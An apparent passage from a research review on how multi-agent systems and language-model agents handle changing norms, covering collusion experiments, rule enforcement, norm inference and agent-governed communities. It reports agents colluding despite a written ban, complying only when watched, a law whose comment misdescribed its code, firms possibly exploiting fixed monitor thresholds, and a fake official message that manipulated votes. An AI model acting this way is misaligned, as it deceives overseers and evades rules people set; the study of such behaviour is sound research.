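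The 2018 system by Dell'Anna and colleagues revises a norm only once its estimates have stopped changing. They assume that agents behave consistently, so the estimates eventually settle. If agents keep changing their behaviour, the system may wait indefinitely or, if it stops waiting, revise the norm based on behaviour that has already ended. Agents could also influence revisions on purpose, much as authors could trigger a new page limit by agreeing to submit long papers.

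Frequent revisions are particularly hard on newcomers. In the typical IRON run, nine norms were in force by step 41, which was only 28 steps after the first collision. Cars later took about that long to cross the junction, so a car that entered at the first collision could have met nine new rules on one journey. IRON's cars could cope because they received every update immediately.

A newcomer that has to infer the rules from observation has a harder task. In *Reading the Room* (2026), language-model agents join a community and try to infer its conventions, such as a symbol or emoticon that every message must contain. One of the prompts includes an instruction to check whether the hypothesis fits every message from established members and whether every message from newcomers violates it, and to revise the hypothesis if there are exceptions. This also treats a norm as a classifier, with the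 established members' behaviour as the labels. If the community changes its convention halfway through, the earlier and later messages contradict each other, and a newcomer that gives them equal weight may not find a rule that fits them all.

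## Do agents follow written norms, and do they keep up when these change?

When the chair changes a norm, the stored text changes at once, but an agent's behaviour changes only if the agent finds the new text, decides to comply, and can fit it into what it was about to do. Some researchers have given agents a formal procedure for this. Language-model agents read the norm along with their other instructions. In one market experiment, a written ban hardly changed their behaviour, but a system of warnings and fines did.

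### Agents that adapt their own programs

An agent that enters an unfamiliar open system has to recognise the norms there, decide whether to follow them, and adapt its behaviour. Much of the earlier work studied how agents make that decision, for example by comparing the benefits of breaking a norm with the likely sanction. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015) instead assume that the agent has decided to comply and ask how it can adapt.

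They start from an agent with an ordinary program, which determines what it would do if there were no norms. Before each step, the agent applies these rules:

1. If its program offers an action that all the norms allow, it takes that action.
2. Otherwise, it takes any possible action that the norms allow, even one its program would never have chosen. Waiting is always possible.
3. If the norms don't allow anything, not even waiting, it stops.

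A rescue robot's program might make it enter a room, search it and leave. A new norm then requires the robot to send a message to the others before leaving. When leaving is the only next step in its program, the robot has to look for another permitted action, and it may send the message even though the program has no such step. But the procedure for choosing an action doesn't rank sending the message above waiting, so the robot could also comply by staying in the room forever. The norm language used here can't require something to happen eventually.

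An agent that follows these rules never takes a forbidden step, whatever the norms are. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this weak compliance and think it isn't enough. They imagine a care robot that must leave the room as soon as a patient's family comes in, and must hold a device as soon as a doctor asks. If both happen at once, the robot stops. It has taken no forbidden step, but the family and the doctor would both say it broke their rule. Under strong compliance, such a stop is therefore a violation.

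An agent provably complies strongly if and only if it never reaches a state in which every possible next step involves a conflict. A conflict arises if the norms require an action that the agent can't perform, require two actions at once, or both require and forbid the same action. A set of norms containing only bans is safe for every agent, because the agent can always wait. Duties are safe under stricter conditions, for example if each applies only when the agent can carry it out and no two apply at once. To save computation, the agent considers only its next step, so it can reach a conflict that planning would have avoided.

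If the norms change, the agent can check its next step against the new set, so in principle it adapts immediately. But Van Riemsdijk and colleagues don't define how the update takes place. The rescue robot stores a flag for a message it still has to send. If the norm changes while the robot is in the room, somebody has to decide whether the flag is still valid. Existing norm instances pose the same problem, but here the flag is inside the agent, where the chair of an open system can't access it.

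### A written ban, and a ban with fines

A language-model agent has no such procedure, so nothing guarantees that its actions comply with the norms it reads. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested how well a written ban works when breaking it is profitable.

Their agents run two firms that sell the same two products in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price:

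P = α − Q / β

Q is the total output of a product, α is the price when output is zero, and β determines how quickly the price falls as output grows. Each agent has instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents can't send each other messages, but each one sees up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and keeps notes for later rounds. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models in this kind of setting may divide the market so that each firm dominates one product and faces little competition.

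Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes, with 90 runs of each. In the first there were no rules. In the second, every prompt contained a ban on coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, with a remark that someone might monitor the firms. The third regime had four components:

- **The rule graph** is a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. Evidence of collusion moves a firm from Active to Warning, then to Fined, then to Suspended. Time or better conduct moves it back. The file also sets the fines, which start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200.
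- **The Oracle** judges the evidence. It is an ordinary program with fixed thresholds and doesn't use a language model. It opens a case if, for example, the firms change their output in step or each concentrates on one product.
- **The Controller** applies the sanctions. It can make only the moves that the file lists, and only when their conditions hold.
- **The log** records every move that the Controller makes or blocks, and nobody can alter past entries. Each entry identifies the case and includes a digital fingerprint of the rule file, so an auditor can match a fine to the exact rules behind it.

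Each round, every firm also received a notice with its own standing, the other firm's standing, the kinds of conduct being observed, and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each product's market was. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. Two equal firms give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while shares of 90% and 10% give 0.82. They compared the results with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own output, and sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). If the equilibrium value is 0.5, a concentration of 0.82 is 64% higher, which puts a run in at least tier 3.

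| | No rules | Written ban | Rule graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect on collusion. When Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, the average collusion tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban, but with GPT-5 Mini it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The rule graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. These were all small, fast models from 2025, and larger ones may comply more with a written ban.

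The ban conflicted with the instruction to maximise profit, and breaking it cost nothing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition under which sanctions should deter a purely selfish firm:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra $300 and leads to a sanction half the time, the sanction has to cost at least $600. Under the written ban, S was zero.

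Even with the rule graph, notices alone were rarely enough. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs, first acting around round five on average. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and only 12 suspensions, and turned down another 244 requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. One firm run by GPT-5 Mini still had a penalty rate of 100% in round 25 and had no clean rounds counting towards relief.

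The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the fines, because firms under the rule graph also received new information every round, including advice to diversify across products. A fourth regime with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The Oracle and the tiers also use the same measures of concentration and specialisation, so a firm that learned to collude in some other way would appear to have stopped colluding on both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

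The rules stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment tested enforcement rather than norm change. But the agents' notes could cause trouble if the rules did change. A firm might write down that it can avoid fines by making at least 20 units of its weaker product. If the authority then tightened the threshold, the next prompt would contain both the old note and a notice that contradicts it.

### Rules inside the agent's own reasoning

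Fines work from outside, by making a breach unprofitable. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, argue that agents should instead check their own conduct, as employees do who think about company policy before they act. In their design, a language-model agent has to do the following before any action with consequences:

1. State what it intends to do.
2. Retrieve the rules that apply.
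3. Reason in writing about whether the action complies.
4. Proceed, revise the action, or pass the decision to a person.

The rules are stored on a separate server in layers for the whole organisation, the workflow, the individual agent and temporary situations such as a supply disruption. Before each call to the model, a small program fetches the rules that apply and puts them at the start of the prompt. An operator can therefore change a rule without reinstalling any agent, and the new text reaches an agent with its next call. This suits changing norms because the agent does not have to remember a rule or notice that it has changed.

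Bandara and colleagues apply the design to a system that orders stock for supermarkets. One agent plans a $45,000 order. A workflow rule requires a person's approval for orders above $10,000, so the agent passes the decision to a manager. Another agent receives a manipulated request to contact a supplier who is not on the approved list, and uses an approved supplier instead.

Their rules also show that a change can have no effect. Suppose the company raises the approval threshold from $10,000 to $50,000. The order for $45,000 would still need a person's confirmation, because an organisation-wide rule requires it for every purchase order. An agent has to satisfy all layers, so whoever relaxes a rule in one layer must check the others too.

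Bandara and colleagues conclude that rules inside an agent's reasoning produce more consistent compliance than external enforcement. Their evaluation covers only four scenarios from the supermarket system, too few to support such a general claim. They also concede that a model may give different answers to the same question about compliance, and that an attacker may be able to persuade it to ignore a rule.

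The Cournot ban was also in the prompt every round, so an agent can break a rule even when the prompt repeats it. The supermarket design adds a compulsory written check, but its task is also easier, because the purchasing agent gains nothing by avoiding the manager, while a Cournot firm gains by colluding. Written rules can be combined with an external monitor such as FORGE, which checks tool calls. The rules can keep a willing agent from attempting forbidden actions, and the monitor blocks the attempts that still occur.

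### Norms that nobody states

Some norms are unwritten, or have no text that a newcomer can find. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn such norms from other agents' behaviour. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, with other agents who are all subject to the same hidden norm. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't already know them from its training. For example, agents may have to stay out of a marked zone, alternate moves with pauses, queue in a zigzag, or use only the seats reserved for their shirt colour. An agent can always break the norm, but everyone then sees a red cross on that agent.

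The newcomer spends 200 steps in this community and writes down what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then test it in new situations where the shortest route to its goals always breaks the norm. It can no longer revise its hypothesis during the test, and it succeeds if it completes its task without breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Success in the same place | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
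| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm stated | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

(The human figures cover 25 of the norms and use only the best performance on each, so an average person would probably do worse.)

Stating the norm more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success, but stating the ban to the Cournot firms had almost no effect. The models differed, but so did the norms. An agent can easily tell whether it is about to enter a marked zone, and walking around it takes a few extra steps. The Cournot firms had to judge when a sensible focus on the cheaper product became illegal market division, and they earned less the more strictly they judged.

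The models' hypotheses improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after another agent had, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's hypothesis was that agents had to stay six squares away from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents come closer than that 173 times without a sanction, but it revised the hypothesis only when it received a sanction itself. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

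Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on different norms of the same type. Its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two established agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages follow the community's convention. Otherwise they answer "No response." They don't tell the newcomer what it did wrong, or even that it broke a rule.

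A newcomer that could only look back at its last ten debates rarely found the convention, even with a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. Results improved when the researchers added a separate component that inferred the convention and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. But this component also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one community, the rule was to include a certain symbol, while individual members also tended to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The component treated all four as compulsory.

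The researchers then limited answers to 200 words and gave established members wordy habits, such as starting with a sonnet, so that copying these habits left less room for the answer. Children in similar experiments copy less when copying has a drawback, but the models kept copying. For the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, both correct answers and compliance with the real rule fell by more than half.

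NormGym included a similar test with a better outcome. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight. Testing only norms that the model had already mastered made a good result more likely. The kind of sanction probably matters too, because a red cross immediately after a move is much more informative than silence after a long message.

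Both experiments kept the norm fixed while the newcomer was learning it, but their results suggest what would happen after an unannounced change. In NormGym, the stronger models' hypotheses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm. An agent that has settled on a hypothesis would probably be slow to notice that it no longer fits. And if agents learn mainly from their own violations, a community would have to sanction nearly all of them to teach a new norm, rather than punish one as an example.

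### When the officers leave

An agent may also comply only while someone is watching. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) studies pedestrians in a simulated town where traffic officers are present one day and absent the next. Each pedestrian is a language-model agent that rates, from 1 to 100, how far the situation justifies breaking a rule. It must comply if the rating is below its personal threshold, which ranges from 40 for a risk-taking fashion designer to 75 for a retired teacher.

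When a café caught fire on the first day, agents running on GPT-4o obeyed the officers at junctions 94% of the time, even when the fire would have justified crossing on red. At the café's exit, which had no officer, they broke traffic rules in about 81% of their decisions, as often as in a run without any officers. The next day, with the officers gone, violation rates were between 4% and 9%.

This does not show that compliance outlasts enforcement, because the fire was also out by then and the agents had no reason to cross on red. In the run without officers, the rates on the second day were almost the same, between 3% and 8%, so the officers' earlier presence made no visible difference. Yehia and colleagues contradict themselves here: in one passage they say the officers' influence persisted, and in another they say it did not. To isolate the effect, they would have to remove the officers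 while the fire was still burning.

Another of their experiments provides better evidence of compliance without enforcement. Two commuters are 15 minutes late and see other people cross on red, with no officer in sight. Ordinary language-model agents followed the crowd 58% of the time, and agents with the threshold only 4%. Removing only the threshold from the design raised the rate to 39%. A check within the agent's reasoning can thus hold without supervision, as Bandara and colleagues would expect. However, the rating prompt states that time pressure does not make a violation necessary, and gives being late as an example that deserves a low score. The agents were applying an instruction that covered their case almost exactly, which is easier than judging a new case.

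### When the agents are replaced

Members of an open system may also switch to a different model overnight. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) investigates which features of a system survive when its agents change. It simulates a mining settlement in which agents fetch water, dig ore and haul it to a store. The settlement's institution checks every attempted act against the state of the world, then either records it in a permanent ledger or refuses it and gives a machine-readable reason.

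They first ran the settlement with agents that followed fixed programs, then replaced these with agents that ran on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Five features stayed the same:

- There was only one accepted history.
- Every invalid act met with a refusal and a reason.
- Agents could recover their duties from the ledger after a restart.
- The institution never accepted the same work twice.
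- It never accepted a false report that a duty was complete.

The test of the last of these was weak, because all 2,581 such reports from the language-model agents were true and the institution never had to reject one. The restart was a harder test. The researchers shut the agents down in the middle of a task. The agents had no stored memory, so afterwards they knew only what the institution disclosed to them, but they still resumed their duties without repeating any work.

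The language-model agents behaved very differently from the programmed agents. In quiet weeks, the institution accepted 16 to 18 acts per run from the programmed agents and 321 to 429 from the language-model agents. When another agent had reserved something they needed, the programmed agents tried to use it about 41 times per run, because their program did not take refusals into account. The language-model agents tried one to three times and gave up, perhaps because they read the reason for the refusal, although Marsden and colleagues could not confirm this with three runs.

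In a further experiment, the programmed agents received a report of a load of ore that did not exist. Agents that trusted the source made roughly 900 attempts per run to act on the report, while agents that distrusted the source made none. The institution refused all 5,455 attempts. An agent with an outdated norm is in a similar position. If the institution checks every act against the current norms, the agent can't do much damage, but it can waste a lot of effort.

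None of these agents was trying to get round the institution. The language model also replaced programs, so the result doesn't show what happens when one language model replaces another. The Cournot ban had opposite effects on Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which suggests that a system that relied on agents' willingness to comply would be more exposed to such a switch.

### What an announcement of a change has to contain

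Take again the chair who raises the page limit to 16 an hour before the deadline, and who now wants every author's agent to act on it. What the announcement needs depends on how the agents work:

| Kind of agent | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A program with its own copy of the limit | Advance notice to the people who maintain it, since the program won't read the announcement |
| An agent that adapts to formal norms | The new norm in its notation, the name of the norm it replaces, the starting time, and what happens to existing duties |
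| A language-model agent | The exact limit in the prompt whenever it is about to submit, the cost of a breach, and an instruction to correct its notes |
| An agent that infers norms from others | An explicit statement of the new norm, and a warning that earlier observations no longer apply |

For a language-model agent, the chair might write: "From 14:00 today, papers may have up to 16 pages, including references. This replaces the limit of 15 pages and also applies to papers already on the server. Authors pay a fee for each extra page. Delete any note that gives a different limit." If the chair wrote only that authors now had a little more space, the agent would have to guess the limit, just as the Cournot firms had to guess how much specialisation was too much.

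Bandara and colleagues would also give the reason for the change. They cite research showing that people follow rules more consistently when they understand them, and expect the same of language models. A reason could also help an agent with a case the chair didn't foresee, such as a 17-page paper whose last page is blank.

The agent also needs a way to check that the announcement is genuine. A rival author could falsely announce a 12-page limit, and an agent that didn't check might cut four pages unnecessarily, much as the miners searched for ore that didn't exist. The announcement should therefore refer to the entry in the normative framework, and the agent should look up the limit there before it acts.

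Some agents will miss the announcement anyway. If the chair later lowers the limit to 14 pages, an agent that still relies on the old figure will submit a paper that is too long. The refusal should include the new limit and the time it took effect, so that a language-model agent has the information it needs to correct the paper. With only an error code, the agent has to guess, like the newcomer who hears "No response." A fixed program may send the same file again, as the programmed miners did, so the framework should also alert the author.

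## What happens to a community whose members can rewrite its rules?

Many communities make their own rules for a shared fishery, forest or irrigation canal, and some of these arrangements last far longer than others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom looked for what the lasting ones had in common. The first four of her principles, as listed in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, come to this:

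1. It is clear where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. What a user may take fits local conditions and what that user has to put in.
3. Most people affected by the rules belong to the group that can change them.
4. Monitors check the condition of the resource and what its users do.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, applied these principles to software by formalising them. Their work concerns systems where nobody is in overall control, members compete for resources, and some members will make mistakes or cheat. In such a system, they argue, it matters more that the allocation procedure endures than that each allocation is the best possible. This suggests judging a community by how long its resource lasts and how many members remain to use it. Experiments with language-model agents that write their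 own rules now measure much the same things.

### Five agents and a lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built GovSim-SelfGovern, in which five language-model agents fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game for good. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity:

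next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch))

A full lake with a capacity of 100 can yield 50 units per round indefinitely, and the five agents need only 35. In two harder versions, the capacity shrinks during the first few rounds.

After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law, written as a short Python program that can change catch limits, penalties, savings, a common treasury, and who belongs to the group. A checker first runs the law on a copy of the community. If the law fails, for example by creating resources out of nothing or setting a catch limit so low that somebody would starve, its author gets an error message and two chances to repair it. Laws that pass the check go to a majority vote. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of what changed in the trial run, but not the code. An approved law runs every round until the agents amend or repeal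 it.

Rehm used eight models, with five runs of each in every condition. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| | Abundance | Duress | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final capacity of the lake | 100 | 65 | 56 |
| Sustainable catch per round | 50 | 32.5 | 28 |
| Successful runs without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful runs with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |

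Under abundance, agents succeeded in 30 of 40 runs when they could make laws and in 21 of 40 when they could not. The p-value for this difference is .035 before correction and .211 after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made, so the improvement could easily be chance. It also varied a lot between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounts for four of the nine additional successes. Without laws, its agents ruined the fishery in 2.6 rounds on average, and with laws they succeeded in four runs out of five. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded every time with or without laws, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three successes to one.

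When food was scarce, laws made almost no difference. A lake that yields 28 units per round can feed four agents but not five, so the community has to find food elsewhere, deliberately lose a member, or let someone starve.

### Laws that name a victim

The agents did write laws to shrink the group. Across the three conditions, they made 2,171 valid proposals and passed 531 of them:

| Kind of law | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
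|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Of the 118 removal laws proposed under fatal scarcity that named the agents to be removed, 91 would have removed at least two at once, and only one of those 91 passed. Agents named in a law voted for it 6% of the time, while agents it would spare voted for it 18% of the time.

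The proposal that passed removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The remaining agent reached round 12, so this counts as the only success under fatal scarcity. A comment in the code described a "fair lottery", but the code ranked agents by how long they had been members. All five had been there from the start, so their order in the program's list decided who stayed. Voters couldn't have noticed this, because they didn't see the code.

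Almost all removal laws (98%) named no agent in their code, and the trial run showed whom they would remove. Under fatal scarcity, agents without extended reasoning voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time if the trial run showed that the law would remove other agents, but only 19% of the time if it showed that the law would remove them.

If the condition for removal was not yet met, the trial run removed nobody, so the ballot listed no victim. Rehm tested how much this mattered using a law that Mistral Small 4's agents had passed. When the fish stock falls to a threshold, the law limits every catch and suspends any agent that can't reach 7 units. In one version, Rehm set the threshold just above the current stock, so the law would remove a named agent immediately. In another, the threshold was 10, well below the current stock, and the ballot showed no effects. Agents approved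 the first version 8.3% of the time and the second 54.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the first on all 60 ballots and approved the second on all 60.

The summary mentioned the removal clause, and two thirds of those who voted on the second version brought it up when they gave their reasons, so the voters had not simply missed it. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, approval fell for both versions, but the gap remained (4.2% against 35.4%).

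Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more to these agents than their ethical beliefs. But the two laws also differ in substance, because one removes somebody now and the other does so only in an emergency that may never come. Of the 66 conditional laws that passed in the simulated communities, only 24 were in runs that later removed a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. Voters who thought a conditional removal might never happen were therefore often right.

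A follow-up test separated the timing from the name:

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate removal** | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| **Removal in a future emergency** | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing made a larger difference than naming the victim. Naming mostly affected the vote of the agent who was named. When the emergency was in the future, naming the victim cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3% if the victim was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% if the victim was another agent.

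The trial run also failed to catch ordinary mistakes. In one run with a treasury, the agents passed a law to top up the savings of any poor member, but its code didn't take the money out of the treasury. Nobody was poor during the trial run, so the payment clause never ran and the law passed. Whenever somebody became poor, the checker cancelled the payment because it created money out of nothing. To catch such faults, the checker would have to try each law in several possible futures, including some in which the law's conditions are met.

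### Notes that changed the vote

In a separate experiment with 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept a removal law fixed and added short notes to the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note. A note that praised sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, while one that told agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. The first note also endorsed removal laws and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

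Another note works as a meta-norm, permitting the removal of an agent only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions. With this note, approval of removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%, while a note saying that the removed agent would not survive lowered it only to 39.6%. Still, more than a fifth of the voters approved a removal that the rule did not permit. As in Artikis's protocol, such a limit would be safer as a condition of power than of permission.

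Rehm also searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash vote for an unnecessary removal. The most effective one was a fake official correction, which falsely stated that the lake could not feed everyone, that the victim had agreed, and that the victim would receive support. It raised approval from 3 to 37 out of 40 ballots. A community that votes on its rules therefore also has to protect the information its members vote on.

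### A treasury, more reasoning, or a ruler

Rehm tried three changes to the community under fatal scarcity, again with 40 runs each:

| Arrangement | Successful runs | Removal laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 |
| One agent decides alone | 15.0% | 32 of 32 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 |
| Majority vote with 100 units in the treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 |

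The treasury and extended reasoning each produced 11 successful communities. All 11 that succeeded with extended reasoning had removed members, whereas 10 of the 11 that succeeded with the treasury kept all five. Agents with extended reasoning also passed about three times as many laws per run. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents fall 7 units short each round, or at most 84 over 12 rounds, so the treasury's 100 units are enough to feed everyone. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute them, and most didn't do so in time. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, while five of the eight models never did.

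The single ruler could pass any valid law, and the checker prevented anyone from removing the ruler. Yet rulers passed slightly fewer laws per run than the voting communities (3.27 against 3.73), and the improvement over voting could be due to chance. Removing the vote didn't solve the problem, though Rehm notes that a ruler with extended reasoning might do better.

Removing a member early seems to help. All seven communities that first did so in rounds 0 to 2 succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. But communities that can agree on a law that early may already have been functioning better.

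### Does the vote itself help?

Rehm's communities with and without laws differed in several ways, since the laws were binding and the agents also had to think about them. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, isolated the vote. Their agents also share a fishery, but nobody tells them how their catch affects their future income. In each round, an agent decides how hard to fish and whether to pay to punish somebody, and it can see how well others are doing. Finally, every agent proposes a norm in its own words, and the group votes on which to adopt. Only the agents' own judgement and their willingness to punish enforce the winning norm.

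The researchers switched the vote and the information about others on and off for three models. A run ended when the fish ran out or the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds at the latest:

| What agents had | Average length of a run |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 rounds |
| Information about others' success | 17.6 rounds |
| A vote on a common norm | 27.1 rounds |

The vote helped much more than the chance to imitate successful agents, who may be successful because they overfish. But its effect depended on the model. With only the vote, groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while groups running on the other two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged 32.3.

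Groups that can change a norm also don't necessarily change it well. In the main experiment, where fish were plentiful, GPT-4o's groups kept nearly the same target for fishing effort throughout and lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1's groups adjusted their target early, raised it cautiously after round 40, and often reached the 50-round limit. Among smaller models, groups that started with altruistic norms sometimes fished so little that someone starved.

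A vote may also help just by making agents think about what the group expects. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents decide how much of a 10-token allowance to give to a common fund. In some runs, they privately asked each agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, and later reminded it of its answers. Average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model, without any vote or common rule. To measure the effect of the norm itself, an experimenter could let a group vote and then discard the result.

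Some votes affect nothing outside the discussion. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) was inspired by Nomic, a game in which players amend the rules as they play. Its agents read a legal problem, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, and each proposes a law, argues for it and votes for one proposal. The winner gets 10 points, but nobody applies the law. The study compared groups of five agents running on the same model with groups of ten agents, each running on a different model.

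Agents voted for themselves more often in the uniform groups than in the mixed groups. In the uniform groups, Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds and Qwen3 in 74%. No model in the mixed groups exceeded 44%. DeepSeek-R1 won most often in the mixed groups (17.5% of rounds), and a quarter of the rounds in those groups had no winner.

The difference in group size makes some of the other comparisons unreliable. Agents in uniform groups returned a vote to an earlier supporter 45% of the time, against 16% in mixed groups, but random voting would produce roughly 20% and 10%. Hota and Jokinen also found that votes linked 25% of the possible pairs of agents in uniform groups, against 11% in mixed groups. Group size alone explains this difference, because if each agent votes for one other agent, a group of five uses 5 of its 20 possible links and a group of ten uses 10 of its 90.

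### Voted rules against evolved rules

Members know their own situation, but they may be bad at designing rules. *Internal vs. External* ran 180 simulations with six agents each to compare constitutions that agents voted for with ones that an outside program had optimised. The voting agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and the agents voted immediately, without debate, with a simple majority deciding.

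The outside program uses the evolutionary method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. It also starts from a blank constitution. A language model proposes changes, the program tests each new constitution in a complete simulation, and the better ones become the basis for further changes. Three separate populations of constitutions occasionally exchange candidates so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea. After 30 steps, the program outputs a constitution that the agents must follow and cannot change.

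There were three settings. In a gridworld, two teams collect materials for building projects and can attack or rob each other. In a public goods game, each agent receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put in a pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally. In a market, agents trade goods without knowing what the others need. An overseer eliminates the worst performer every ten turns. The score combines productivity P, the share of agents that survive V, and conflict C:

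S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

These are the averages over ten runs:

| Setting | No constitution | Voted | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool × 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool × 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved rules clearly won in the gridworld and in the original public goods game, where the multiplier was 1.5. In trading, the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that no general rule helps there, because a good offer depends on what the other trader wants.

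The evolved constitution for public goods requires agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to spend one token punishing someone who contributed less, and to announce that they will contribute. With a multiplier of 1.5, everyone who follows it receives 15 tokens per round. The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the constitution. At 0.75, each agent gives up 10 tokens and gets 7.5 back, so everyone would be better off contributing nothing. The evolved constitution fell from first place to last. The voting agents knew the multiplier when they wrote their rules, and they did better than agents without a constitution at every value.

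The score understates the damage because it divides the agents' wealth by what they would earn from full contributions at the same multiplier. The evolved rules therefore score almost the same at 1.5 and at 0.75, even though the agents' income has halved. In the middle row, where the multiplier is 1.0, contributions only move tokens between agents, so the three groups should earn the same in total. Something else, such as wasted turns, must have affected their scores.

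The comparison has other weaknesses. In the gridworld, the overseer eliminated every agent before the end of every run, so even the productive and peaceful community under the winning constitution died out. The researchers describe each evolved constitution as the one with the highest average over the same ten random seeds that they used for the comparison. If they chose it from several candidates on that basis, the results are biased towards evolution. On the other hand, nobody repeated the search after the multiplier changed. An operator who noticed the change could repeat it and might find that agents should now keep their tokens. The experiment shows the harm an outdated rule does, and that harm depends on how quickly somebody replaces the rule.

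### Why some agents write penalties and others don't

The voting agents in *Internal vs. External* never proposed that anyone pay to punish someone else, in 30 runs across the three settings. The paper attributes this to a reluctance to make rules that punish fellow members, which an outside program doesn't share, and suggests that this reluctance explains much of the difference in performance.

The evidence for this is weak. In 29 of the 30 runs, the voters adopted penalties, such as a 5% reduction in an agent's share, but they never proposed that an agent bear the cost of punishing another. Ten of the runs were in the trading game, which has no action for punishing anyone. In the public goods game, no agent spent any tokens on punishment in any run, with or without the evolved rule. The threat of punishment may have made agents comply, but the plain instruction to contribute 10 tokens could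 also explain the result.

Nobody could carry out the voters' penalties, which was a different problem. One trading community put weak performers on a "performance improvement plan" and exempted successful traders from elimination, although it had no power over the overseer. Some other communities assigned mentors to weak performers. The voters lacked the institutional power their rules assumed, like a reviewer who sends an email declaring a paper accepted.

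The settings also differed in who wrote the rules and in what would follow from a penalty:

| Setting | Who writes the rules | How a penalty takes effect | What they wrote |
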